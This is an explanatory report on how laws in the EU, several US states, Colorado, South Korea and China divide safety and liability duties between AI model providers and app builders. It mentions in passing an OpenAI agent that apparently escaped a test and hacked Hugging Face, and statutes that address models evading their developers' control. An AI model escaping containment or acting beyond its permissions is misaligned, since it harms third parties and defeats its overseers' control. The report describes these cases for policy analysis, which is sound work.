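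Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, which suggests that each supplier should inform the builder directly. Schnurr prefers passing information along the chain, so the assistant's maker would get what it needs from the model providers and give it to the builder. Each firm would then deal only with firms it already has a contract with.

Passing information along the supply chain saves a lot of paperwork. Suppose 1,000 recruitment tools run on the same assistant, which contains models from five providers. If each tool's maker needed an agreement with the assistant's maker and all five providers, there would be 6,000 agreements. If the information passed through the assistant's maker instead, there would be only 1,005, 1,000 with the tools' makers and five with the providers.

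The drawback is that if the assistant's maker asks the model providers the wrong questions, all 1,000 builders get incomplete answers. Food tracing has the same weakness, since a single business with poor records can stop a trace. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't specify what firms further up the chain owe one another, and wants the Commission to give guidance. For instance, a builder that rents Anthropic's model from AWS would depend on AWS to get test results from Anthropic, but the article doesn't expressly give AWS a right to them.

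For important warnings, combining several channels seems better. A model provider could publish general information for everyone, answer technical questions through the supply chain, and notify every builder it can reach of a dangerous fault. Schnurr likewise recommends several channels and wants suppliers to volunteer some information, because a builder can't ask about a fault it doesn't know about. Sensitive material could go to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the builder. However, sending it only to a regulator might not satisfy Article 25(4) as it stands.

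### How far should a supplier's duties go?

Schnurr also proposes limits on Article 25(4).

- A supplier should owe help only if it has a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning that system.
- It should be able to rule out high-risk use, for example in its terms of service. This shouldn't protect a supplier that has such a contract and knew of and accepted the use, perhaps because it advertised its product for that purpose.
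- It should have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific legal duty. The more its product affects the system's risks, the more a builder could ask.

The last limit is reasonable and would usually favour builders of thin apps. Nearly all of a thin app's behaviour comes from the model, so its builder could justify asking the model provider for a lot.

The first two limits would protect suppliers that don't know where their products are used. For example, an AI agent assessing an applicant may look something up on a website, and it would be absurd to require a written agreement with the website's owner. But the limits would also protect large model providers, which are in a very different position from the website's owner.

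Both papers had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these companies are not responsible for the contents, and Schnurr is a professor at the University of Regensburg. Still, Microsoft supplies AI models and cloud services to other firms and would benefit from narrower duties on suppliers. Booking.com's interests are less obvious, since a company that builds on other firms' models might want those firms to give it more help.

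### Leaving by declaration

The strongest objection to these exemptions is that a supplier can escape its duties by writing one sentence that bans high-risk use. Article 25(2) already allows this for AI systems, and Schnurr would allow something similar under Article 25(4). The supplier would save the cost of documentation and testing access but could still collect money from customers who ignored the ban. The builder would still have all the duties of a high-risk provider, but less information for meeting them.

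A written ban may not stop anyone, as the toys advertised as running on Gemini suggest. A ban on ranking job applicants would be even easier to ignore, because companies use recruitment tools internally, where consumer groups have no product label to check.

To guard against "superficial declarations", Schnurr's proposal makes an exception for suppliers that knew about the use and accepted it. But someone would have to prove that knowledge, and a supplier that doesn't monitor how customers use its model will know less than one that does. The exception could therefore give suppliers a reason not to monitor use. One remedy would be to recognise a ban only if the supplier makes reasonable efforts to enforce it. Schnurr asks the Commission to clarify whether bans under Article 25(2) need technical safeguards.

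The wording of the Act also counts against extending the exemption. Lawmakers amended both paragraphs in July 2026 and still put the exemption only in Article 25(2). They may have overlooked the difference, but a court could equally conclude that they meant to deny component suppliers the exemption.

On the other hand, a model provider should be free to decide that its model isn't good enough for hiring decisions. Forcing it to support such uses could lead it to raise prices for everyone or withdraw from the EU. Careful builders who see a clear ban can also go to another provider, so a provider that wants their business has a reason not to impose one. Anthropic, for example, sets conditions for employers that use its models to screen job applicants, so it would find it hard to claim that it bans that use.

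## Where do other countries and US states put the duty?

The EU AI Act regulates both model providers and app builders. US states have mostly written separate laws for each, so a state can regulate one group closely and require almost nothing of the other. Colorado, South Korea and China each cover both groups in one set of rules, but divide the duties very differently.

### Laws for the largest model providers

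California, New York and Illinois have similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial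 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take the same approach. The Illinois details below come from the version the state Senate passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
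| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The dates are from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

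All three laws exclude the builder of a thin app, however many users it has, because it trains no model. Fine-tuning hardly changes this. The tutoring company that fine-tuned a model on 20,000 conversations would have needed about 24 million times as much computing power to reach the laws' threshold. When someone modifies an existing model, the laws also count the computing power used in the original training run. However, California and New York require that the firm itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so fine-tuning a frontier model isn't enough to make a firm its developer in those states. Illinois's wording is less clear, though its revenue threshold would still exempt a small firm from the main duties.

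Many model providers are exempt too. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about a sixteenth of the computing power needed to fall under these laws. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If an app runs on a small, cheap model, these laws may therefore place no duty on any firm in its supply chain. California's legislators deliberately left this gap to avoid burdening smaller companies, and acknowledged that they might need another law later.

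The laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers to harm themselves in separate conversations probably wouldn't qualify.

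Illinois's audits resemble those in food safety in that the company chooses and pays its auditor, as the Peanut Corporation of America did. Illinois does bar the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the company meets the law's requirements, including the requirement to follow its own framework. It doesn't check how the model behaves in other firms' apps. An app builder could read the published, redacted report when choosing a provider, but would still have to test its own product.

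### California's companion chatbot law

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, takes the opposite approach and puts the duty on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this covers more than the chatbot's developer. A company that only sells an app builder access to its model probably isn't an operator.

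A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Its operator must

- tell users that it is an AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
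- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

A builder can do all of this without changing the model. The notices are part of the interface, and the builder can run a filter that detects messages about suicide and displays a helpline number. But the law sets no minimum standard for how well the protocol must work, so a builder could publish a good description of a filter that misses half the messages it is meant to catch.

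Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, plus legal fees. If 200 users each proved one violation, the builder would owe at least $200,000. That is more than App A, the invented homework tutor, earns in a year, so even a small builder has a financial reason to comply.

The rules for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to ask. They also cover less than parents might expect. Kumma, the AI teddy bear, talked about sexual roleplay and explained how to light matches. The rules cover sexual images and telling a child to do something sexual, so they may not cover talk of sexual roleplay, and the law has no rule about matches. Kumma's maker would still probably count as an operator if the bear remembered children between conversations, because the law excludes voice assistants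 only if they don't sustain relationships and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses.

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless it was not foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. According to DLA Piper (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because it might have amounted to a ban on children's use of chatbots. That concern seems right for a thin app, because a builder that rents a model can make bad answers less frequent but can hardly show that the model is incapable of giving one. The builder would have needed strong evidence from the provider to sell to children at all, so the rule might have put indirect pressure on providers.

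Newsom has since signed a bill restricting teenagers' interactions with chatbots, one of 13 child-safety bills enacted in September, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Steve Padilla, the state senator behind SB 243, proposed tighter rules on sexual content for minors in SB 300. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* lists TechNet, a technology trade group, among the bill's opponents. In January 2026 Padilla introduced SB 867, which proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots. A toy maker could obey this ban without help from the model provider, but the ban would also remove safer toys from sale.

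### Colorado: the developer informs, the deployer explains

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates important decisions rather than conversations. It applies when automated technology materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits.

Colorado's new law replaces a 2024 act that required organisations using AI to take steps against discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked that act in April 2026. The new law focuses on notices and consumers' rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

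Suppose a recruitment agency in Denver uses Clerk, the applicant-ranking tool from the EU example. Clerk's maker is the developer and the agency is the deployer.

| Clerk's maker must | The agency must |
|---|---|
| Describe intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations | Tell applicants that it uses the tool |
| Describe the kinds of training data, as far as it knows them | Explain a rejection, and the tool's part in it, within 30 days |
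| Explain how to monitor the tool and review its output | Let rejected applicants correct wrong data |
| Give notice of updates that materially affect the tool | Offer a human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Keep version identifiers and change logs for three years | Keep records of compliance for three years |

A rejected applicant can also ask for the tool's name, its version number and its developer. This is better for tracing a harm than the EU's logging rule, which doesn't expressly require a version number. But the tool's version number may not identify the version of the model inside it.

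The model provider's position is less clear. The maker of a component counts as a developer if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in such decisions, but not if someone else integrated it without the maker's actual knowledge. A provider of a general-purpose model therefore has a reason not to ask what its customers are building. Even a provider that counts as a developer may owe Clerk's maker nothing, because the law requires developers to give documentation and update notices to deployers. Clerk's maker would have to get the information it needs by contract.

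Colorado limits one kind of contract that hurts small builders. If an applicant wins a discrimination case, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, and the law voids any indemnity clause that would make one pay for the other's part in the discrimination. The law makes an exception for a developer that gave the required information and whose customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended.

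Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, a firm that can fix a violation normally gets 60 days to do so before facing enforcement, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, for which the state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 each. But the legislature assumed the work needs only 0.4 of a full-time employee and gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first financial year, which won't pay for much checking of documents.

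### South Korea's small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop AI from companies that use another firm's AI in their own products. Both are "AI business operators", and some duties can apply to either.

The company that offers a generative AI product to users, which for a thin app is the builder, must tell them in advance that the product uses AI and must label its output. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documentation. If the developer has already taken these measures, a firm that builds on its system without significantly changing what it does can largely rely on them. This avoids duplicated work but gives the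 builder less reason to test for problems in its own setting.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a large provider, so compliance with the act probably depends more on the ministry's orders and on companies' concern for their reputations.

### How China registers models and apps

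China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to get approval before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs a full approval process for models and a lighter one for apps that use an approved model.

1. The model provider checks whether the rules apply. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not tools that a company uses internally.
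2. The provider assesses its model. A technical standard from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model had to answer at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 acceptably. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025.
3. The provider sends its assessment, user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions to the CAC's provincial office.
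4. The provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national office. If the national office accepts it, the model gets a filing number and appears on a public list.
5. An app builder that calls the filed model directly registers the app with its local CAC office. It doesn't need to repeat the national review.
6. The builder displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

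Under this system, the shared model is tested and filed once, and each app built on it shows that it uses the filed version. The public label also identifies whose model is in the product, information that parents of Kumma's owners don't have. A builder that fine-tunes the model would probably have to file it again, since the lighter route is for apps that call a filed model without changing it.

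However, the tests reflect the Chinese government's priorities. Their first category is content that violates "core socialist values", so a filing number is weak evidence that a model will respond well to a teenager in crisis.

The model provider and the app builder are both responsible for content, because the measures define "provider" broadly enough to include companies that offer generative AI through an interface. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, report it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. A company whose app adds little to the model can block the output but depends on the model provider for a lasting fix. The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws allow fines.

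### One companion app under five sets of rules

Consider a small company that rents a frontier model from a large provider and sells a virtual friend for $10 a month.

| Rules | Model provider's duties | App builder's duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Publish a framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical incidents | None |
| California's SB 243 | None | Notices, suicide protocol, safeguards for known minors |
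| Colorado's SB 26-189 | None | None, if its usage policy bans important decisions |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Manage the model's risks | Tell users it is AI, label output |
| China's interim measures | Assess and file the model, correct illegal output | Register the app, name the model, stop illegal output |

The virtual friend easily qualifies for Colorado's exclusion, which covers chatbots that only give information, make recommendations or generate other content, as long as nobody markets or intends them for important decisions and a usage policy prohibits using them that way.

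SB 243 is the only law in the table that specifically requires this builder to prepare for suicidal users. A separate New York law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. In December 2025, China's CAC proposed going further by having a person take over the conversation when a user of a humanlike AI service expresses an intention to commit suicide. That could save lives, but staffing it around the clock would be difficult for a company with App A's margin of a dollar per subscriber.

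SB 243 regulates only builders, but this probably won't backfire as it does in Laufer and colleagues' game, because few buyers of companion apps reward safety. The more practical problem is that the provider has no duty to help the builder. If the provider's model becomes less safe after 100 messages, the builder has to discover this and work around it.

### What falls between the laws, and what they cover twice

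The largest gap in California's laws is ordinary dangerous advice. If the virtual friend recommends a week-long fast or a risky mix of drugs, the harm is far too small for SB 53 to cover. The advice may not count as self-harm content under SB 243 either, unless the user wanted to be hurt. The homework tutor may not count as a companion chatbot, in which case SB 243 would not cover it at all. No law in the table clearly requires either firm to test for such advice, although general consumer law may apply.

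The laws also leave a gap when a less powerful model gives dangerous help. If a fine-tuned open-weight model below the threshold helps someone plan an attack, its provider has no duty under the three frontier laws, and SB 243 doesn't require the builder to look for such misuse. Even above the threshold, only the developer has to report a critical incident, and the builder has no duty to tell the developer about it, even though the builder may be the only firm that has seen the conversation.

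An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would narrow these gaps. As introduced, it would require both frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. It would presumably still leave out most thin apps, since it covers chatbot providers only if they are large.

Some of the overlap is useful. A company that trains a frontier model and also sells its own companion app must obey both SB 53 and SB 243, which deal with different hazards. In China, the provider and the builder can both filter out illegal answers, so one can catch what the other misses. Other overlap mainly adds paperwork. From January 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. All three laws provide for accepting reports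 made under a suitable federal standard instead, which would reduce duplication.

### Early evidence on compliance

Most of these laws are too new to judge. New York had opened registration for large developers by November 2026, according to The Paypers, but neither its law nor Illinois's is in force. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual anonymized summary of critical incidents. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether a particular company reported what it should have.

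Operators of companion chatbots don't have to send California their first annual reports until July 2027. These reports will give the number of crisis referrals, but a high number could mean either that an app detects distress well or that many of its users are in distress.

The best evidence so far suggests that SB 243 had not made Character.AI or Replika adopt strong safeguards everywhere, months after it took effect. Liao and colleagues found that companion apps were then far less likely than general chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis help. This doesn't prove that the companies broke the law, because SB 243 requires a protocol rather than a particular success rate, and the researchers worked in Singapore, where the apps may behave differently.

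China has reported the most enforcement. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 105 apps. There are probably many more apps than models, so many builders may not have registered, though registration, the lighter route, was still new. In June 2025 the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign whose targets included unregistered services. That total also covers other violations, such as tools for making fake videos of people, and it doesn't show whether the remaining apps became safer.

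## Who pays when an AI app harms someone?

Someone harmed by an AI app, for example by the homework tutor's dangerous diet advice, may be entitled to compensation even if no law required anyone to prevent the harm. Claims over contaminated food show how the cost of compensation can pass from the seller back to its suppliers.

### When food makes someone ill

A diner who catches *Salmonella* from a restaurant salad can usually claim compensation without proving that the restaurant was careless. In most US states, a business that sells contaminated food is strictly liable for the illness it causes. In the EU, strict liability falls mainly on whoever made the food, including a restaurant. A shop that just resold it is normally liable only if it can't name its supplier. In both the US and the EU, the diner must still prove that the food was contaminated and caused the illness.

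The restaurant can then try to recover the money from its supplier. Supply contracts often include an indemnity for this, and many buyers also require suppliers to carry liability insurance. If the lettuce arrived contaminated, the cost may pass from the restaurant to the distributor and then to the packer. But the right to recover money is worth little if the supplier can't pay. The Peanut Corporation of America filed for bankruptcy in February 2009, so customers such as Kellogg couldn't count on recovering their losses.

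Food poisoning very rarely leads to a legal claim. *Food safety and product liability* (Buzby and Frenzen, 1999), by two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, estimated that far fewer than one in 10,000 American cases ended in a lawsuit. The estimate is old, but most people still recover within days, don't know which meal made them ill, and would have to pay a lawyer more than the claim is worth. Someone harmed by an AI app at least knows which app it was, but suing over a minor harm would still cost more than the claim is worth.

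### The EU's new liability rules

The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while the old rules still apply to products that were on the market before then.

Each member state has to pass its own law to implement the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Austrian victims may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a national law implements it.

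The main change for AI is that software now clearly counts as a product. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) states in its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, that this includes AI systems and cloud-based software. A free app is also covered if a company supplies it in the course of business.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users, so a tutor for teenagers has to be safe for them. A warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't make a defective app safe.

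Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. They can't claim for financial loss, discrimination or privacy breaches alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand therefore has to pay for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Applicants whom Clerk unfairly rejected, or Chat & Ask AI users whose messages leaked, would have to rely on other laws.

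Bad advice from a chatbot may not count as a product defect. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes.

The tutor's builder could argue that its diet advice was also just information. But unlike a newspaper, which prints what a person wrote, the tutor is software that generates new text for each user. The recitals also make a manufacturer liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The case for liability seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

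### The homework tutor under the directive

Suppose the tutor goes on sale in Europe in January 2027, and the parents of the student who was hospitalized claim €3 million.

The builder is liable as the manufacturer because it developed the tutor and sells it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the model wrote the answer. It may also be liable for a defect introduced by a model update that it didn't notice. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that a defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software within its control, which includes updates that it lets another company supply.

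The provider is liable as a component maker if its model was defective and made the tutor defective. If the provider has no base in the EU, the parents can also sue its importer or authorised representative there. The provider might argue that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it sometimes gives bad diet advice. It also has a defence if it can prove the tutor's design caused the problem, for example because the builder told the model never to refuse a request.

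The parents must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways.

- Once the parents have shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the firms they are suing to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs.
- If a firm fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because of the model's complexity, the parents need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

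The firms can try to rebut each presumption. Because these disclosure duties apply to defendants, the parents have good reason to sue the provider as well as the builder.

If the court finds both firms liable, the parents can collect the full €3 million from either. Suppose the builder has only €200,000, so the provider pays the €3 million and then seeks the builder's share. Even if a court sets that share at 30%, or €900,000, the provider can't recover more than €200,000. Under joint liability, the provider rather than the injured student therefore bears the risk that the builder can't pay.

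The directive also lets a company that builds someone else's software into its product agree in advance to give up its right to recover money from the software's maker, but only if that maker is a small business, with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. This is meant to protect a small supplier with a large customer. A thin app usually has a small builder that depends on a very large supplier, so OpenAI couldn't use this rule against the tutor's builder.

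OpenAI's limit on what builders can recover from it may still be valid in Europe. The directive largely leaves recourse between firms to national law, and its ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. One could argue, though, that by allowing waivers only for small suppliers, lawmakers meant to rule them out for large ones.

If the tutor ran on a free, open-source model that its maker released outside any commercial activity, the parents could sue only the builder. It is less clear whether this exception covers open-weight models from large companies such as Meta, which may have commercial reasons for giving them away.

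### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who need to prove that someone was at fault, for example in discrimination cases that product liability doesn't cover. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

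Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

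The AI Act requires precautions but doesn't give injured people compensation. The Product Liability Directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation, and it covers only products that have reached the market or come into use. So it wouldn't help Hugging Face, the company an OpenAI agent hacked after escaping from a test. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants new rules to cover harm during testing and development, which would fill part of this gap.

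Victims can sometimes use other laws. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) compares this with a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised. He argues that companies should be responsible for AI as they are for employees. Under that rule, app builders couldn't blame the software. Neither case decides whether a builder could recover the money from a separate model provider.

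### Google and Character.AI

The most important US case about a supplier's liability for someone else's AI app began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming deeply attached to one of the app's fictional characters. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, where both had worked.

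In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the plaintiff's claim against Google relied partly on the component-parts doctrine. The ruling, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out two ways a component's maker can be liable under Florida law.

1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

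The second route can apply even if the component itself is not defective. But taking part in the design is not always enough. The judge cited an earlier case in which a company designed a car seat with the car's manufacturer, and that work did not count as substantial participation in integrating the seat.

Google argued that Character.AI contained none of its proprietary parts. The judge agreed that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised cloud hardware. In May 2025 the judge let the claim that Google was a supplier proceed, along with a claim that Google knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. To support the second claim, Garcia had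 pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models and to cloud services tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

The judge also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, and not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. A lawsuit against the tutor's builder might face the same limit. Missing age checks would be a design fault, but the builder could argue that the diet advice was an idea, not part of the design.

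The ruling doesn't establish that Google did anything wrong, because at this early stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Other courts don't have to follow the decision. Google denied making the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also had closer ties to Character.AI than most model providers have to their customers. It licensed Character.AI's technology and hired back key engineers, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog.

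The claims did not go to trial. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed to settle cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents didn't disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026).

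An ordinary provider is in some ways easier to sue than Google was, because it plainly supplies the model inside the app. The victim could use the first route by showing that the model itself was defective. The second route looks harder if the provider sells everyone the same access and takes no part in designing the app. This gives providers a reason not to help with safety, since one that sends engineers to help a toy company add child-safety features has a greater risk of liability through the second route than one that only sells the company access. Courts could reduce this problem by not counting safety advice alone as substantial participation.

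### The American debate in autumn 2026

The Trump administration has backed liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among its supporters. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents settle whether the developer or the company using the AI should pay.

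Several proposals in Congress address who pays when an AI app harms someone. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, distinguishes most clearly between developers and deployers. It would let people sue developers for defective AI, while deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

A newer bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with criminal and civil penalties (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act focuses on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

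The builder of a thin app doesn't fit neatly into the category of deployer or developer, because it deploys the provider's model but also develops the product that people use. A law that treats the builder only as a deployer might let it avoid liability for an unsafe app that it hadn't technically modified, while a law that treats it only as a developer might make it pay for faults in a model that it can't repair. A bill for these apps would need to cover the builder's own design choices separately from the model.

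Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could ask companies to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override might remove the right to sue under California's companion chatbot law.

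Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing AI bills that address company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Greater liability could also make companies less open about risks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to discourage public warnings, because a warning can later help prove that the company foresaw the harm. That would hurt app builders, who need providers to tell them about a model's weaknesses. A law could require providers to disclose those weaknesses, or have courts count disclosure in their favor.

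### Firms too poor to pay

Liability makes a firm careful only if the firm has something to lose. Suppose an app builder has $200,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the builder can pay only $200,000 before it goes bankrupt, so its expected payment is $2,000 a year.

Suppose paying people to review risky conversations would cost $10,000 a year and halve the chance of harm. The review would prevent $25,000 of expected harm but would cut the builder's expected bill by only $1,000. A builder that cares only about money won't pay for it. Making the law stricter or the damages larger wouldn't help, because the builder would still lose at most $200,000. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

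Larger app companies may also be unable to pay damages. Garcia alleged that Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character Technologies, in which Google licensed the model and rehired the founders, left a "shell of a company". No court decided whether that was true, but a victim who can sue only the app company has reason to worry if its money and staff have gone elsewhere.

The table compares several rules for the same builder. It leaves out legal and administrative costs, and assumes that the provider can pay and recovers whatever the builder has.

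| Rule | Builder's expected cost | Provider's expected cost | Expected harm left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the builder is liable | $2,000 | $0 | $48,000 |
| Builder must carry $1 million of insurance | $12,000 | $0 | $38,000 |
| Builder must carry $5 million of insurance | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both are jointly liable | $2,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| Only the provider is liable | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |

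Joint liability hardly changes the builder's incentives, but it gives the provider a reason to act. The $10,000 review would save the provider $24,000, so the provider could require the builder to carry it out, or even pay for it. Often the provider could do better by improving the model or its filters for every customer at once.

However, joint liability doesn't help the victim if the provider isn't liable. Under the EU directive, the provider pays only if its model was defective. If the harm came entirely from the builder's own code, the victim can collect only the builder's $200,000. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable firm is insolvent, but doesn't require them to.

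Compulsory insurance would cover the builder's own mistakes as well. With $5 million of cover, the premium would be at least $50,000 a year. The review would cut expected claims by $25,000, and the premium could fall by the same amount. If it did, the builder would gain $15,000 by paying for the review. This works only if the insurer can check that the review takes place and lowers the premium in response. If the insurer can't tell careful builders from careless ones, it will charge them all the same premium, and careful builders will again gain nothing financially from the review.

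Insurers also have little data on how often AI apps injure people, so they might set premiums very high or refuse cover. The EU directive doesn't make insurance compulsory, but the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. Requiring cover only for riskier apps, such as children's toys and medical tools, would be a more practical start than requiring it for everyone.

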